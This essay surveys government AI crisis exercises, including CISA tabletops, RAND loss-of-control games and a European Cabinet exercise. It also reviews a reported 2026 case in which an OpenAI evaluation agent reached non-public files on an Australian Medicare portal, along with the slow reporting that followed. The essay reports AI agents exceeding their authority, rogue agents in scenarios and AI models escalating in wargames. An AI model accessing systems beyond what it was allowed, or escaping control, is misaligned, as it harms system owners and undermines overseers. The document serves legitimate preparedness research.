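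In the scenario, hackers bypassed an AI agent that an organisation had customised to defend its email system. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) reported that the organisers divided the exercise into three modules and kept some of the government participants out until the third. The companies therefore had to brief newcomers in the middle of an incident, as they would if they had called the government in late. This design is clever because explaining a problem to an outsider quickly shows which facts nobody has written down.

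Accounts differ on how much CISA disclosed. Axios reported that CISA had not revealed the incident, "as is standard practice with any tabletop exercise", and FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that the agency had not given details of the modules. But WaterISAC, an information-sharing group for water utilities, said in its notice *AI Preparedness/Resilience* that CISA published the scenario document with its injects, discussion questions and desired outcomes. The reporters may have written their stories before the document came out.

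The exercise was about attacks on AI systems, a narrower subject than the one the ministers discussed in Sydney. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* quoted the working definition of an incident, which covered threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of the information stored on them. The threat also had to disrupt the AI system's behaviour enough to require someone to step in. A criminal's use of a working model to break into a bank does not clearly fit this definition. Nobody in the scenario had to decide whether to hold back a model's release.

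CISA has published little about what participants learned. Clayton Romans, who helped run the JCDC, told Axios that the exercise had helped CISA and the companies work out whom to contact in each other's organisations. He also told FedScoop that it aimed to establish a common vocabulary. Both are modest, but realistic for a four-hour discussion.

Scale AI hosted the second exercise later that year. CISA used it to test a draft playbook for how companies and the government should work together in an AI incident. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the participants included companies that run critical infrastructure and were adding AI to their operations.

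About 150 specialists took part across the two exercises, so the second was probably larger than the first. CISA's page about the series includes the first scenario but not the second, and it has no after-action report for either exercise, so outsiders can't tell what problems the second group found in the draft or whether CISA fixed them.

### A participant's objection

The companies quoted in CISA's press releases only praised the exercise. In his post *Thoughts*, Lucas, a participant who works in AI security, also praised how CISA ran it but objected that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve. He wanted the organisers to ask what specific information each participant lacked and what would make someone else willing to provide it.

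Lucas suspected that companies already had enough ways to share information but saw more risk than benefit in doing so. A group like the JCDC can contain a company's customers, suppliers and competitors. If a security firm tells the whole group that attackers can fool its AI product, other members can protect themselves, but its customers may cancel their contracts and its competitors may mention the flaw in their sales pitches. Lucas suggested more detailed rules on who receives which information and what to remove from a report before sharing it.

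This is a strong criticism, and it applies to any exercise with a vague objective. Participants can agree that sharing information is good and still share none afterwards. An organiser could test this directly by giving one company's representative a damaging secret and seeing when, and with whom, they share it. But participants may share more readily in an exercise than when their own company's money is at stake.

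Lucas also doubted that AI incidents differ much from ordinary cyber incidents, whereas participants told Axios that they would need a different playbook. CISA's November 2026 alert on attackers who use AI agents partly supports him. CISA said these tools change only the speed and scale of attacks, not the attackers' methods or the flaws they target. Lucas's argument is weaker when a model acts without a malicious user, because ordinary incident plans assume an intruder, and the organisation that has to stop the model may be the one that was testing it.

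### What became of the playbook

CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, just before the change of administration in Washington. It explains how JCDC partners can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA may do with the information. Explaining how the information may be used partly answers Lucas, because a company that knows where its report will go can better judge the risk of sending it. But sharing remained voluntary, so a company with a strong reason to stay silent could still withhold a report.

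CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said the agency would update the playbook regularly, but no updated edition seems to be public. In September 2025, eight months after CISA published the playbook, its page on the exercises still described it as a document the agency planned to write.

CISA's priorities had changed by then and changed again in 2026. Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026) listed the tasks that Executive Order 14409 gave the agency in June. They included issuing directives to federal agencies, but not a new playbook or an exercise.

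The White House has also ordered an information-sharing centre for AI threats within the Department of Homeland Security. The centre would do much of what the playbook was meant to do. However, Briefly's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, an undated summary and a weak source, quotes an official calling the plan "a pre-decisional memo right now". There is no sign that CISA withdrew the playbook. It more likely fell out of use as the agency turned to other work, though JCDC members may still follow it privately.

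### What is public in each country

The Five Country Ministerial communiqué gives "collective resilience" as the reason for sharing lessons from national AI exercises. But no named government exercise on frontier AI from 2025 or 2026 is widely known in any of the five countries. One may be recorded in an obscure source, such as a department's annual report.

Australia has published the most about exercises in general. Its National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) held Exercise Nexus in Canberra from 3 to 5 June 2026, with more than 260 partners from federal and state agencies and 30 industry and non-government organisations. NEMA's *Exercise Nexus 2026* (2026) describes a scenario in which monsoonal floods coincided with landslides, transport accidents involving radioactive material and a national telecommunications failure. NEMA did not mention AI. A telecommunications failure requires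 much of the same coordination whether a storm or an AI model causes it, so the exercise could still have taught officials something relevant to an AI incident, though not who can ask an American developer to suspend a model.

*Test your scenario* offers three workplace scenarios: a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and a grant application with false citations. It recommends three to five participants. The guide is a good introduction to the method, but it would not teach a company how Australia would respond to a dangerous model.

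In the United States, CISA does not appear to have announced another AI exercise since 2024. In its October 2026 strategy, it promised to "modernize planning and exercises" through advanced analytics and work across sectors, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. That could include AI scenarios, but ExecutiveGov did not report any. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes 26 AI crisis games that the think tank ran between June 2025 and February 2026. RAND ran them on its own initiative, so they were not national exercises.

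AI companies also hold their own exercises. Anthropic, OpenAI and others have privately rehearsed for a rogue AI that damages banks, telecommunications or utilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relayed a report by Axios. Some of the planning covers how to educate Congress after such an event. If companies and governments rehearse separately, neither practises the handover between them, which was the most useful part of CISA's first exercise.

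In October 2026, Britain said it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported that UK AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport would develop ways to contain such incidents. Neither account mentions an exercise, though one would be an obvious way to test those plans.

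Canada's public record is thinner. In their renewed partnership of October 2026, Canada and Britain promised to share lessons on building domestic resilience, according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. These could include lessons from exercises, though the two governments did not say so. New Zealand's record is thinner still. Before the Sydney meeting, its minister, Mark Mitchell, listed AI among the subjects for discussion in New Zealand National Party's *Five Country Ministers meet on security challenges* (2026), a statement on the governing party's website. The statement does not show that New Zealand has held an exercise.

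The exercises were most likely held in private, since the ministers presumably had something to share. They may have been small, perhaps lasting a few hours and involving officials from one or two departments. Some may have been general crisis exercises with an AI element, which a minister could loosely call an AI exercise.

Governments have good reason to keep after-action reports private, because a list of unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker. They have less reason to withhold scenarios. In 2024, CISA released its injects and discussion questions without revealing participants' answers, and the five governments could do the same.

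## What officials decided in the published exercises

The best public evidence of how officials handle an AI crisis comes from exercises that research organisations designed, because the five governments have kept most of their own private. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, is a partial exception. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a full-day exercise that the office held with the think tank CIGI in spring 2025, though they call the findings preliminary. RAND and its partners have published far more.

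### Three European Cabinets and a model called FlowGPT

RAND Europe, UK AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed an exercise for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND published the findings on 1 July 2026. Each country's session had 15 to 20 participants, who played Cabinet members over two turns.

In the first turn, criminals use a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The developer needs that support and still controls access to the model, so the Cabinet can press it hard to tighten its safeguards or ban suspicious accounts.

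In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears, with equivalent capabilities and few safety constraints. Criminals can now run that model on their own computers, so the attacks would continue even if FlowGPT's developer did everything the Cabinet asks.

This design separates measures that depend on the developer from measures that work against any model. A better filter on FlowGPT helps only in the first turn, while repairing a hospital's network helps in both. A real Cabinet would probably have some warning of the second problem, because open-weight models were still several months behind closed ones that summer.

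Shamir and colleagues say that six issues dominated all three sessions, although their summary lists seven. The most basic was when a wave of attacks stops being a routine operational problem and becomes a national crisis. Officials had no agreed trigger, so they spent time debating what they were facing that they could have spent responding. An attack on one hospital is a matter for the police, and attacks on 40 hospitals in a week are clearly a crisis, but there is no obvious line between the two.

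Acting against the developer was awkward because the government had backed it. Ministers would have to admit that their oversight had failed and accept the political and economic damage from confronting a strategic asset. For Australia or New Zealand, the developer would probably be American, so a dispute would instead damage diplomatic relations.

Officials also had no reliable way to check the model's risks themselves. They relied on the developer's voluntary assessments, which might have been biased, and on whatever else the company chose to share. If ministers had made independent testing a condition of the government's funding, they would have had results before the attacks began.

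The players' proposals for protecting vulnerable systems ranged from limits on access to the model to simulated attacks on critical infrastructure. Restricting access does little once criminals have the open-weight model. Simulated attacks remain useful, but they take time to arrange. National agencies also had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed, so they couldn't tell which ones to protect first.

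When deciding how to cooperate with allies, officials chose between sharing threat intelligence only within small, trusted groups and sharing it widely, even with potential adversaries. A small group can move quickly and keep secrets. But criminals with an open-weight model can attack from anywhere, and the servers they use may be in a country outside the group. Warning that country about an unpatched flaw would help both its defenders and its hackers. Germany, the Netherlands and France are not in the Five Eyes, so they can't assume they would receive the intelligence its members share with one another.

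Officials also discussed how to use the crisis, since it brought attention, money and political will that could go into lasting preparations. Most of the priorities they named are things a government could do without waiting for a crisis:

- agree on thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis;
- review how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems are to AI-enabled attacks;
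- build the technical capacity to evaluate models independently of their developers;
- plan specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk, which officials found more useful than broad warnings or silence;
- set up international arrangements that governments can activate quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow;
- arrange a regular flow of information from developers, using public funding and procurement as leverage.

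Thresholds require the fewest resources of any item on the list. A government might decide, for example, that attacks on two critical sectors within 48 hours count as a national crisis. Crossing the threshold should probably only require ministers to meet. If it automatically brought in emergency measures, officials might hesitate to report that attackers had crossed it.

Independent evaluation is much more expensive, but in the first turn it would have improved the Cabinet's decisions by showing what FlowGPT could do and whether a stricter filter would stop the criminals. In the second turn, test results would mainly have helped defenders prepare.

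### RAND's simulated meetings in Washington

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises cover more speculative crises. Experts disagree about the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In many of the games, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of Cabinet-level officials who recommend a course of action to the president.

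Each game lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. It is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, an expert briefs the group on the crisis, and the players discuss courses of action that their fictional staff have drafted. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse, and the players have to reconsider their advice. RAND's analysts then go through the notes to find which judgements the decisions depended on, and which capabilities and plans the players wanted.

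RAND has played these games many times. Rich Girven, who works on them, counted 52 games in nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours by the time RAND published its first report in October 2025. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Four of the scenarios have the most informative published results:

| Scenario | Games | The crisis |
|---|---|---|
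| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support. |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, water and power leaves 26 people dead in Los Angeles. A week later, officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and are spreading worldwide. |
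| Viral Uplift | 10 | Someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic. States and other groups race to get similar weapons. |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits American anger over AI safety and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. |

RAND says it has also published a report on 17 games that it held or set in Europe. Some of these may also be among the 26 games in its report on loss of control, which includes a scenario called European Energy, so adding the two totals could count some games twice.

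### Deciding before anyone knows who attacked

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, nobody knows who launched the cyberattack, and the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they thought they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

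RAND reports that the players saw that these responses ruled each other out. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its deep cooperation. In the second turn, AI agents turn out to be responsible. A group that had guessed wrong and moved forces towards Taiwan would have alienated China, whose help it now needed most.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But they also worried about further attacks, which made them favour more aggressive action. Officials in a real crisis would feel the same conflict between waiting until they know who attacked and acting before the next attack comes.

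Players in all four games wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers, whose cooperation the government would need. Some players suggested physical switches, because a remote shutdown might fail on a machine that an attacker already controls. A switch that can stop every car in a city would be an attractive target, and players in two games raised concerns about security and civil rights.

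After the second turn, players wanted to strike back at the AI agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area and would damage some of the infrastructure the players were trying to save. In one game, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks needed for any coordinated response.

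The players' sharpest disagreement about the public was over whether civilians should help. Some thought the threat was serious enough to ask people to destroy dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The two groups that discussed the question agreed that the government needed a plan for talking to the public, but they did not agree on what it should tell people to do.

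Players in the Societal Warfare games also struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack blended into one another. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies. Players thought that the United States and its allies would do better to identify the culprit jointly, but RAND found that the mechanisms for this were still lacking. This matters for the coordinated response that the Sydney ministers said they wanted, since their five governments will have trouble coordinating if they disagree about who attacked.

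### Racing China or making a deal

In Two Moonshots, the players disagreed about what the United States should do with a possible lead in AI. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up American work. Others worried more about the technology's threats to humanity, and RAND reports that they were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

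Both sides would have benefited from knowing whether the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage. If it does, a delay of a few months could be disastrous, and players who believed this were ready to bypass the government's normal procedures. But if rivals can catch up within a year, an aggressive response risks a confrontation for little gain. Some of the disagreement arose because players defined AGI differently, which affected how much time they thought they had.

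The players also had to judge whether the American company's claim was true. The company was asking for government support, which gave it a reason to exaggerate. In the FlowGPT exercises, the developer instead had a reason to make its model look safer than it was. Officials needed their own testers in both cases. If the American company's claim proved true, the players could help the company in several ways, including investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or classified data.

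In Viral Uplift, 119 participants across ten games debated whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people and states that might misuse them. They also disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats or only makes existing ones somewhat worse. Restricting models makes more sense if they let novices make pathogens, because there would then be too many potential attackers to watch. If models mainly help trained scientists, governments can watch that limited group instead.

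The 2025 laboratory trial of novices gives the first view some support, but only for that year's models. According to RAND, the exercise participants' highest priority for new capabilities was better biological surveillance and early warning. That priority does not depend on which view is right, because these capabilities would help against a virus from any source, including nature.

### How players behave in an AI race

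Nobody plays China in Robot Insurgency, so players can recommend cooperation without an opponent who might refuse it, demand something in return or cheat. In an older game, Intelligence Rising, separate teams play the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop "radically transformative AI".

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three lead facilitators learned from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent specialist interviewed the facilitators to identify recurring patterns, which the study groups into twelve clusters.

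The companies usually ended up in a race. They emphasised safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. American companies sided with the United States and Chinese ones with China, and the losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Many games had no single winner, because several teams reached the goal at about the same time.

Theft of model weights or the secrets behind training methods was one of the most common events in the games. Disruptions to the chip supply caused instability and slowed progress, but didn't stop it. Government policy was mostly slow and reactive. Cooperation usually succeeded only when a government imposed it, for example by nationalising companies or forming a partnership with them. Deception was common even after teams had agreed to slow down.

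These results make the RAND players' hopes for Chinese cooperation look optimistic. Players in all four Robot Insurgency games thought a back channel to Beijing would help. It would make a first conversation easier, but American officials could not use it to check whether China was keeping its side of a bargain. The results of the two games don't contradict each other, though, because a rogue AI that attacks everyone gives rivals a much stronger reason to cooperate than a race does.

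The evidence from Intelligence Rising has limits. Its designers built the game around race-like conditions, so a race among the companies was always likely. The facilitators also want the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and they might remember the alarming games best. Their summary uses words such as "often" and "generally", which could mean 25 of the 43 games or 40 of them. Running the game also made them more worried about a military conflict over AI, and more willing to accept a Chinese "win" if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

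### How far the results can be trusted

The sample in the FlowGPT exercises is three groups, not 45 to 60 officials, because people in the same room hear each other's answers and a confident speaker can sway the rest. If a problem came up in all three groups, the 95% Wilson interval for how often it would come up in similar groups runs from about 44% to 100%. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes a random sample, and all three groups worked through the same scenario from one team of designers.

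Many of the people who played American officials had never been officials. RAND's breakdown of the four Robot Insurgency games adds up to 50 players, including 17 current or former government principals or staff and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the 17 officials were in the fourth game, which had no analysts, while nine of the 12 players in the third game were junior analysts. A finding from "all four games" therefore comes from one group of officials and three groups made up mostly of analysts.

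Designers can also build a finding into the scenario without meaning to. RAND hid the attacker's identity in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, and the players then said they needed to know it. The FlowGPT Cabinet had no independent evaluation of the model, and the officials then asked for one. Treating these requests as findings is close to circular, because the scenarios withheld the information. The players' reasons are more informative, because the conflict between confronting China and asking for its help would also exist in a real attack.

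According to RAND, players in the Societal Warfare games found that hostile propaganda succeeds because its audience already distrusts government and AI companies, not because it is convincing. That may well be true, but a game like this can't establish it. The players were acting as policymakers, so they could only guess how the public would react. An experiment with ordinary citizens would be much better evidence.

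Small changes in a game can change its outcome. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a wargame between two nuclear states in which AI models were the players. The models avoided war in the first version, and again when the designers gave one side extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons once the designers told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. The designers ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't be sure of the cause. Human officials may also react differently. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between its four games to sharpen the discussion, so any differences between those games may have come from the changes as well as from the different groups of players.

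A player who recommends cutting off a national champion also doesn't have to face its employees or risk losing the next election, so the exercises probably overstate how readily ministers would act. The published priorities weren't costed either. RAND's players asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, among many other things. A fixed budget would force each group to choose, and officials would learn much more about what matters most.

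None of these exercises had a control group, such as a matching group that faced the same crisis with one capability added or removed. RAND has suggested that future Robot Insurgency games might let players identify the attacker quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. If RAND randomly assigned groups to the old and new versions, it could measure whether the added capability helps.

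Testing the effect of rapid attribution would take many games. Suppose that 80% of groups with rapid attribution choose a response that suits the real attacker, compared with 40% of groups without it. RAND would need about 23 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 550 people at 12 per group. A ministry is unlikely to do that, but an organisation that has already run hundreds of simulations could. In *Play to prevent how wargames can map AI nuclear dangers*, the European Leadership Network urges governments and funders to support more experimental wargames for a similar reason, to learn how people behave under pressure.

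### Why one failure can be enough

Girven describes RAND's goal as "not prediction but preparedness". On this view, players look for missing plans and powers, and one clear failure is enough to reveal a gap, so most of the statistical objections matter much less. War on the Rocks also accepts that exploratory games are useful, though it criticises games that claim to be scientific experiments.

This is a good reply, but its strength depends on who failed. If a serving official doesn't know what would trigger a crisis response in her own department, she has found a real problem. An analyst who plays the Treasury secretary for two hours may not know about an existing plan, particularly if it is secret.

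In a simulation in Washington in April 2025, participants played foreign governments and US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) quotes one attendee as saying there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies. He may have been right, but an exercise at a conference can't establish which plans the government has.

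After a failure like this, someone should ask the responsible department the next day whether the plan exists and, if so, why the players had not heard of it. A plan that senior officials don't know about is also a problem, but it is easier to fix than a missing one.

The FlowGPT findings meet this standard best. The players were senior officials of the countries concerned, who would probably know whether their governments had agreed on crisis thresholds or reviewed the exposure of critical systems. The request for independent evaluation is harder to judge because the scenario made the Cabinet depend on the developer. Each government could settle this by checking whether it has staff who can test a frontier model and whether they could get access to one during a crisis.

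### Checking whether officials got better

The simplest way to check whether an exercise helped is to see what has changed after six months, such as whether the government has written down its threshold and whether the developer must now share test results under its funding contract. Both questions have clear answers, but a written threshold does not prove that officials would use it under pressure.

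A later test would be stronger evidence. Organisers would choose the measures in advance, such as how many minutes a warning takes to reach the right department, whether the lawyers name a valid legal power, and how many vulnerable organisations receive practical advice. They would also need a new scenario, because officials who had already played FlowGPT might do better just by remembering that an open-weight rival was coming.

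The test also needs a comparison group, because officials might improve for other reasons, such as a real attack in the meantime. A government could draw lots to decide which half of its departments exercise in spring and which in winter, then give them all the same surprise test in autumn, before the second half has exercised. This would add little expense, since departments rarely all exercise at once. The assessors should not know which departments had already taken part.

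Even this design might not settle the question in a small government. Suppose eight of the ten departments that exercised in spring pass the autumn test, and only four of the other ten do. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Several allied governments could get a clearer answer by using the same test and combining their results, without revealing which department failed.

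Real incidents are a more natural test, but they are harder to interpret. The departments that exercise most may already have been well organised, so a good response doesn't prove that the exercise helped. Surveys of players are easier to run. They can show whether players learned something or changed their minds, but not whether they would make a better decision months later in a real emergency. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that separate work will evaluate how Intelligence Rising affects its participants.

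## Crisis plans and the reporting of real incidents

In September 2026 the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on one of its health websites almost three months earlier. The agent did little damage, but after OpenAI reported the incident, the news took nine days to get from a public mailbox to the prime minister's office.

Whether a warning about an AI model comes from a test or a real incident, a government needs four things to act on it quickly:

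- a lead agency, named in advance, so that whoever receives the warning knows where to send it;
- a threshold at which officials must involve ministers, which the European officials in the FlowGPT exercises lacked;
- a duty or an agreement under which developers tell the government what happened;
- a channel to allies, who may use the same model or the same vulnerable software.

### The Medicare portal incident, day by day

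During an evaluation, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers find aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

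On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Most of the dates up to 19 September come from those documents, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). These dates are in Australian time, so the agent's access on 18 June US time appears as 19 June.

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
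|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reaches non-public files on the portal. | Nobody, as far as is known |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident during a review of past runs. | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws. | Nobody in government, because the email goes unnoticed |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox. | The cyber security team at Services Australia, which runs the portal |
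| 14 September | The team begins to check the claim. | The agency's technology executives |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw. | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The news reaches the centre of government. | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the incident. | The public |

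OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the incident, according to TechRadar. *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the company's discovery to 11 August in the United States, so OpenAI took 54 days to notice the incident and another 30 to email the government. It found the incident only because it reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

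OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but the company could have called the government on the first day and said that it was still checking. It also had an obvious opportunity when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Altman may not have known about the incident by then, although his security team did.

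OpenAI is harder to blame for the government's own nine-day delay. The company's email described a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia handled it like any other tip from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later and started to check the claim after the weekend. That may be fast enough for most tips, but a message from OpenAI about its own agent should have gone to senior officials immediately.

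The delay continued after the flaw was confirmed. ASD knew on 15 September, but the AI Safety Institute, which has the government's specialists in how models behave, found out four days later. A plan that listed the institute among the first bodies to call would have prevented this with almost no extra work.

Albanese complained to Altman about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and admitted it should have handled its response better. In early October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry.

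### Which rules applied

No known Australian rule required OpenAI to report the incident. AI companies decide for themselves whether to disclose intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Australia does require some operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, as a minister explained in CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. But operators can only report incidents they know about, and the portal's operator had detected nothing in June. The developer found the incident in August but had no equivalent duty to report it.

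It is less clear whether OpenAI broke another law. HeadTopics reported that the agent had not broken any current law. But Australia prohibits computer intrusions, and Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether the law had been broken. The Australian Federal Police later told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Computer crime offences often depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are difficult to apply when nobody told the agent to break in.

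### What Australia changed

The government first set up a taskforce and started a forensic investigation with ASD's help. The portal was an old system, so Gallagher asked for its data to be moved to the government's better-protected open data site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in unauthorised ways.

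On 12 October the inquiry's bipartisan committee sent Albanese its early advice. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That condition gives Australia leverage only over companies that want to train models there. OpenAI, for example, could train every model in the United States and still run an agent that reaches an Australian website.

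On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three that bear on reporting and liability:

- Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers that disclose them.
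- Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal law reform, including an offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

Australian ministers promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that don't notify the government rapidly or don't allow independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would do the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But the government does not plan to introduce the legislation until 2027, and in early December a developer in OpenAI's position still had no clear legal duty to report. Albanese said that national standards due by the end of 2026 would set out how companies must notify the government, though the deadline for reporting was still undecided.

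The government has not published the review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". Outsiders can't check that claim, and it is hard to reconcile with a portal intrusion that went undetected for almost three months. Services Australia helped conduct the review, so it was judging its own handling of the email.

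### The case for an AI crisis plan

Months before the incident became public, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argued in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that Australia was relying on the wrong plans. The government's crisis management framework assigns a lead minister and a coordinating department to each kind of hazard it lists, but it does not list AI. They wrote that officials would probably use the arrangements for cyber incidents, under which the cyber security minister leads the response and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates it.

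Those arrangements cover only threats to systems and data, as did the definition of an incident in CISA's first exercise. If a model guided someone through making a biological weapon, the cyber security minister would be an odd choice to lead the response, and officials would need help from biologists and the model's developer more than from network specialists.

The government's general approach to AI doesn't settle who would lead either. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that agencies and regulators keep responsibility for AI harms in their own fields, while the AI Safety Institute advises them. This makes sense for a faulty medical device, which the medicines regulator already knows how to deal with, but it works less well for a general-purpose model that could cause harm in several fields at once.

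Grundy and Sadler want the framework to list AI incidents explicitly, and they want a dedicated plan for responding to them. Before a crisis, officials would get to know developers, data centre operators and safety experts, and agree who can authorise each measure, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or isolating affected systems. The plan would include lines of communication with other countries, especially the United States, and the National Emergency Management Agency would test it in exercises.

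China is reportedly the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Its emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines set severity levels and four phases of response. The severity levels are worth copying because they give officials a threshold. But a published plan is weak evidence that Chinese officials would respond well.

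The Medicare incident only partly supports the case for a separate plan. An agent that gets into non-public files is clearly a cyber incident, so the existing arrangements applied, and they were still slow. A second plan could add confusion, because officials might have to work out which plan to follow if an AI agent broke into a hospital's network. The government could avoid this by naming one default lead for all AI incidents and adding an AI section to the existing cyber plan, with a list of people to call at each developer. Biological and loss-of-control scenarios would still need a plan of their own.

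An August 2025 survey of 64 experts in AI and governance also suggests that Australia was poorly prepared. It asked them to rate current government measures as "inadequate", "moderately adequate" or "adequate" for five threats: unreliable agents, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of open-weight models, wider access to dangerous capabilities, and loss of control. *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist by the people who ran the survey, reports that between 78% and 93% chose "inadequate", depending on the threat. For agents that exceed their authority, the threat closest to the Medicare incident, 80% chose "inadequate", 9% "moderately adequate" and 11% "adequate", according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

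The experts also estimated how likely each threat was to cause more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in losses within five years. They put wider access to dangerous capabilities at 40–50% and loss of control at 10–20%. The harm from the Medicare incident was far below both thresholds.

Even in a random sample of 64 people, a result of 78% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Selection bias is a bigger concern, since experts who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. The survey also predates the AI Safety Institute and the review. It is decent evidence that many specialists were dissatisfied in 2025, but it can't show whether the arrangements of late 2026 are adequate.

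### Britain and Canada

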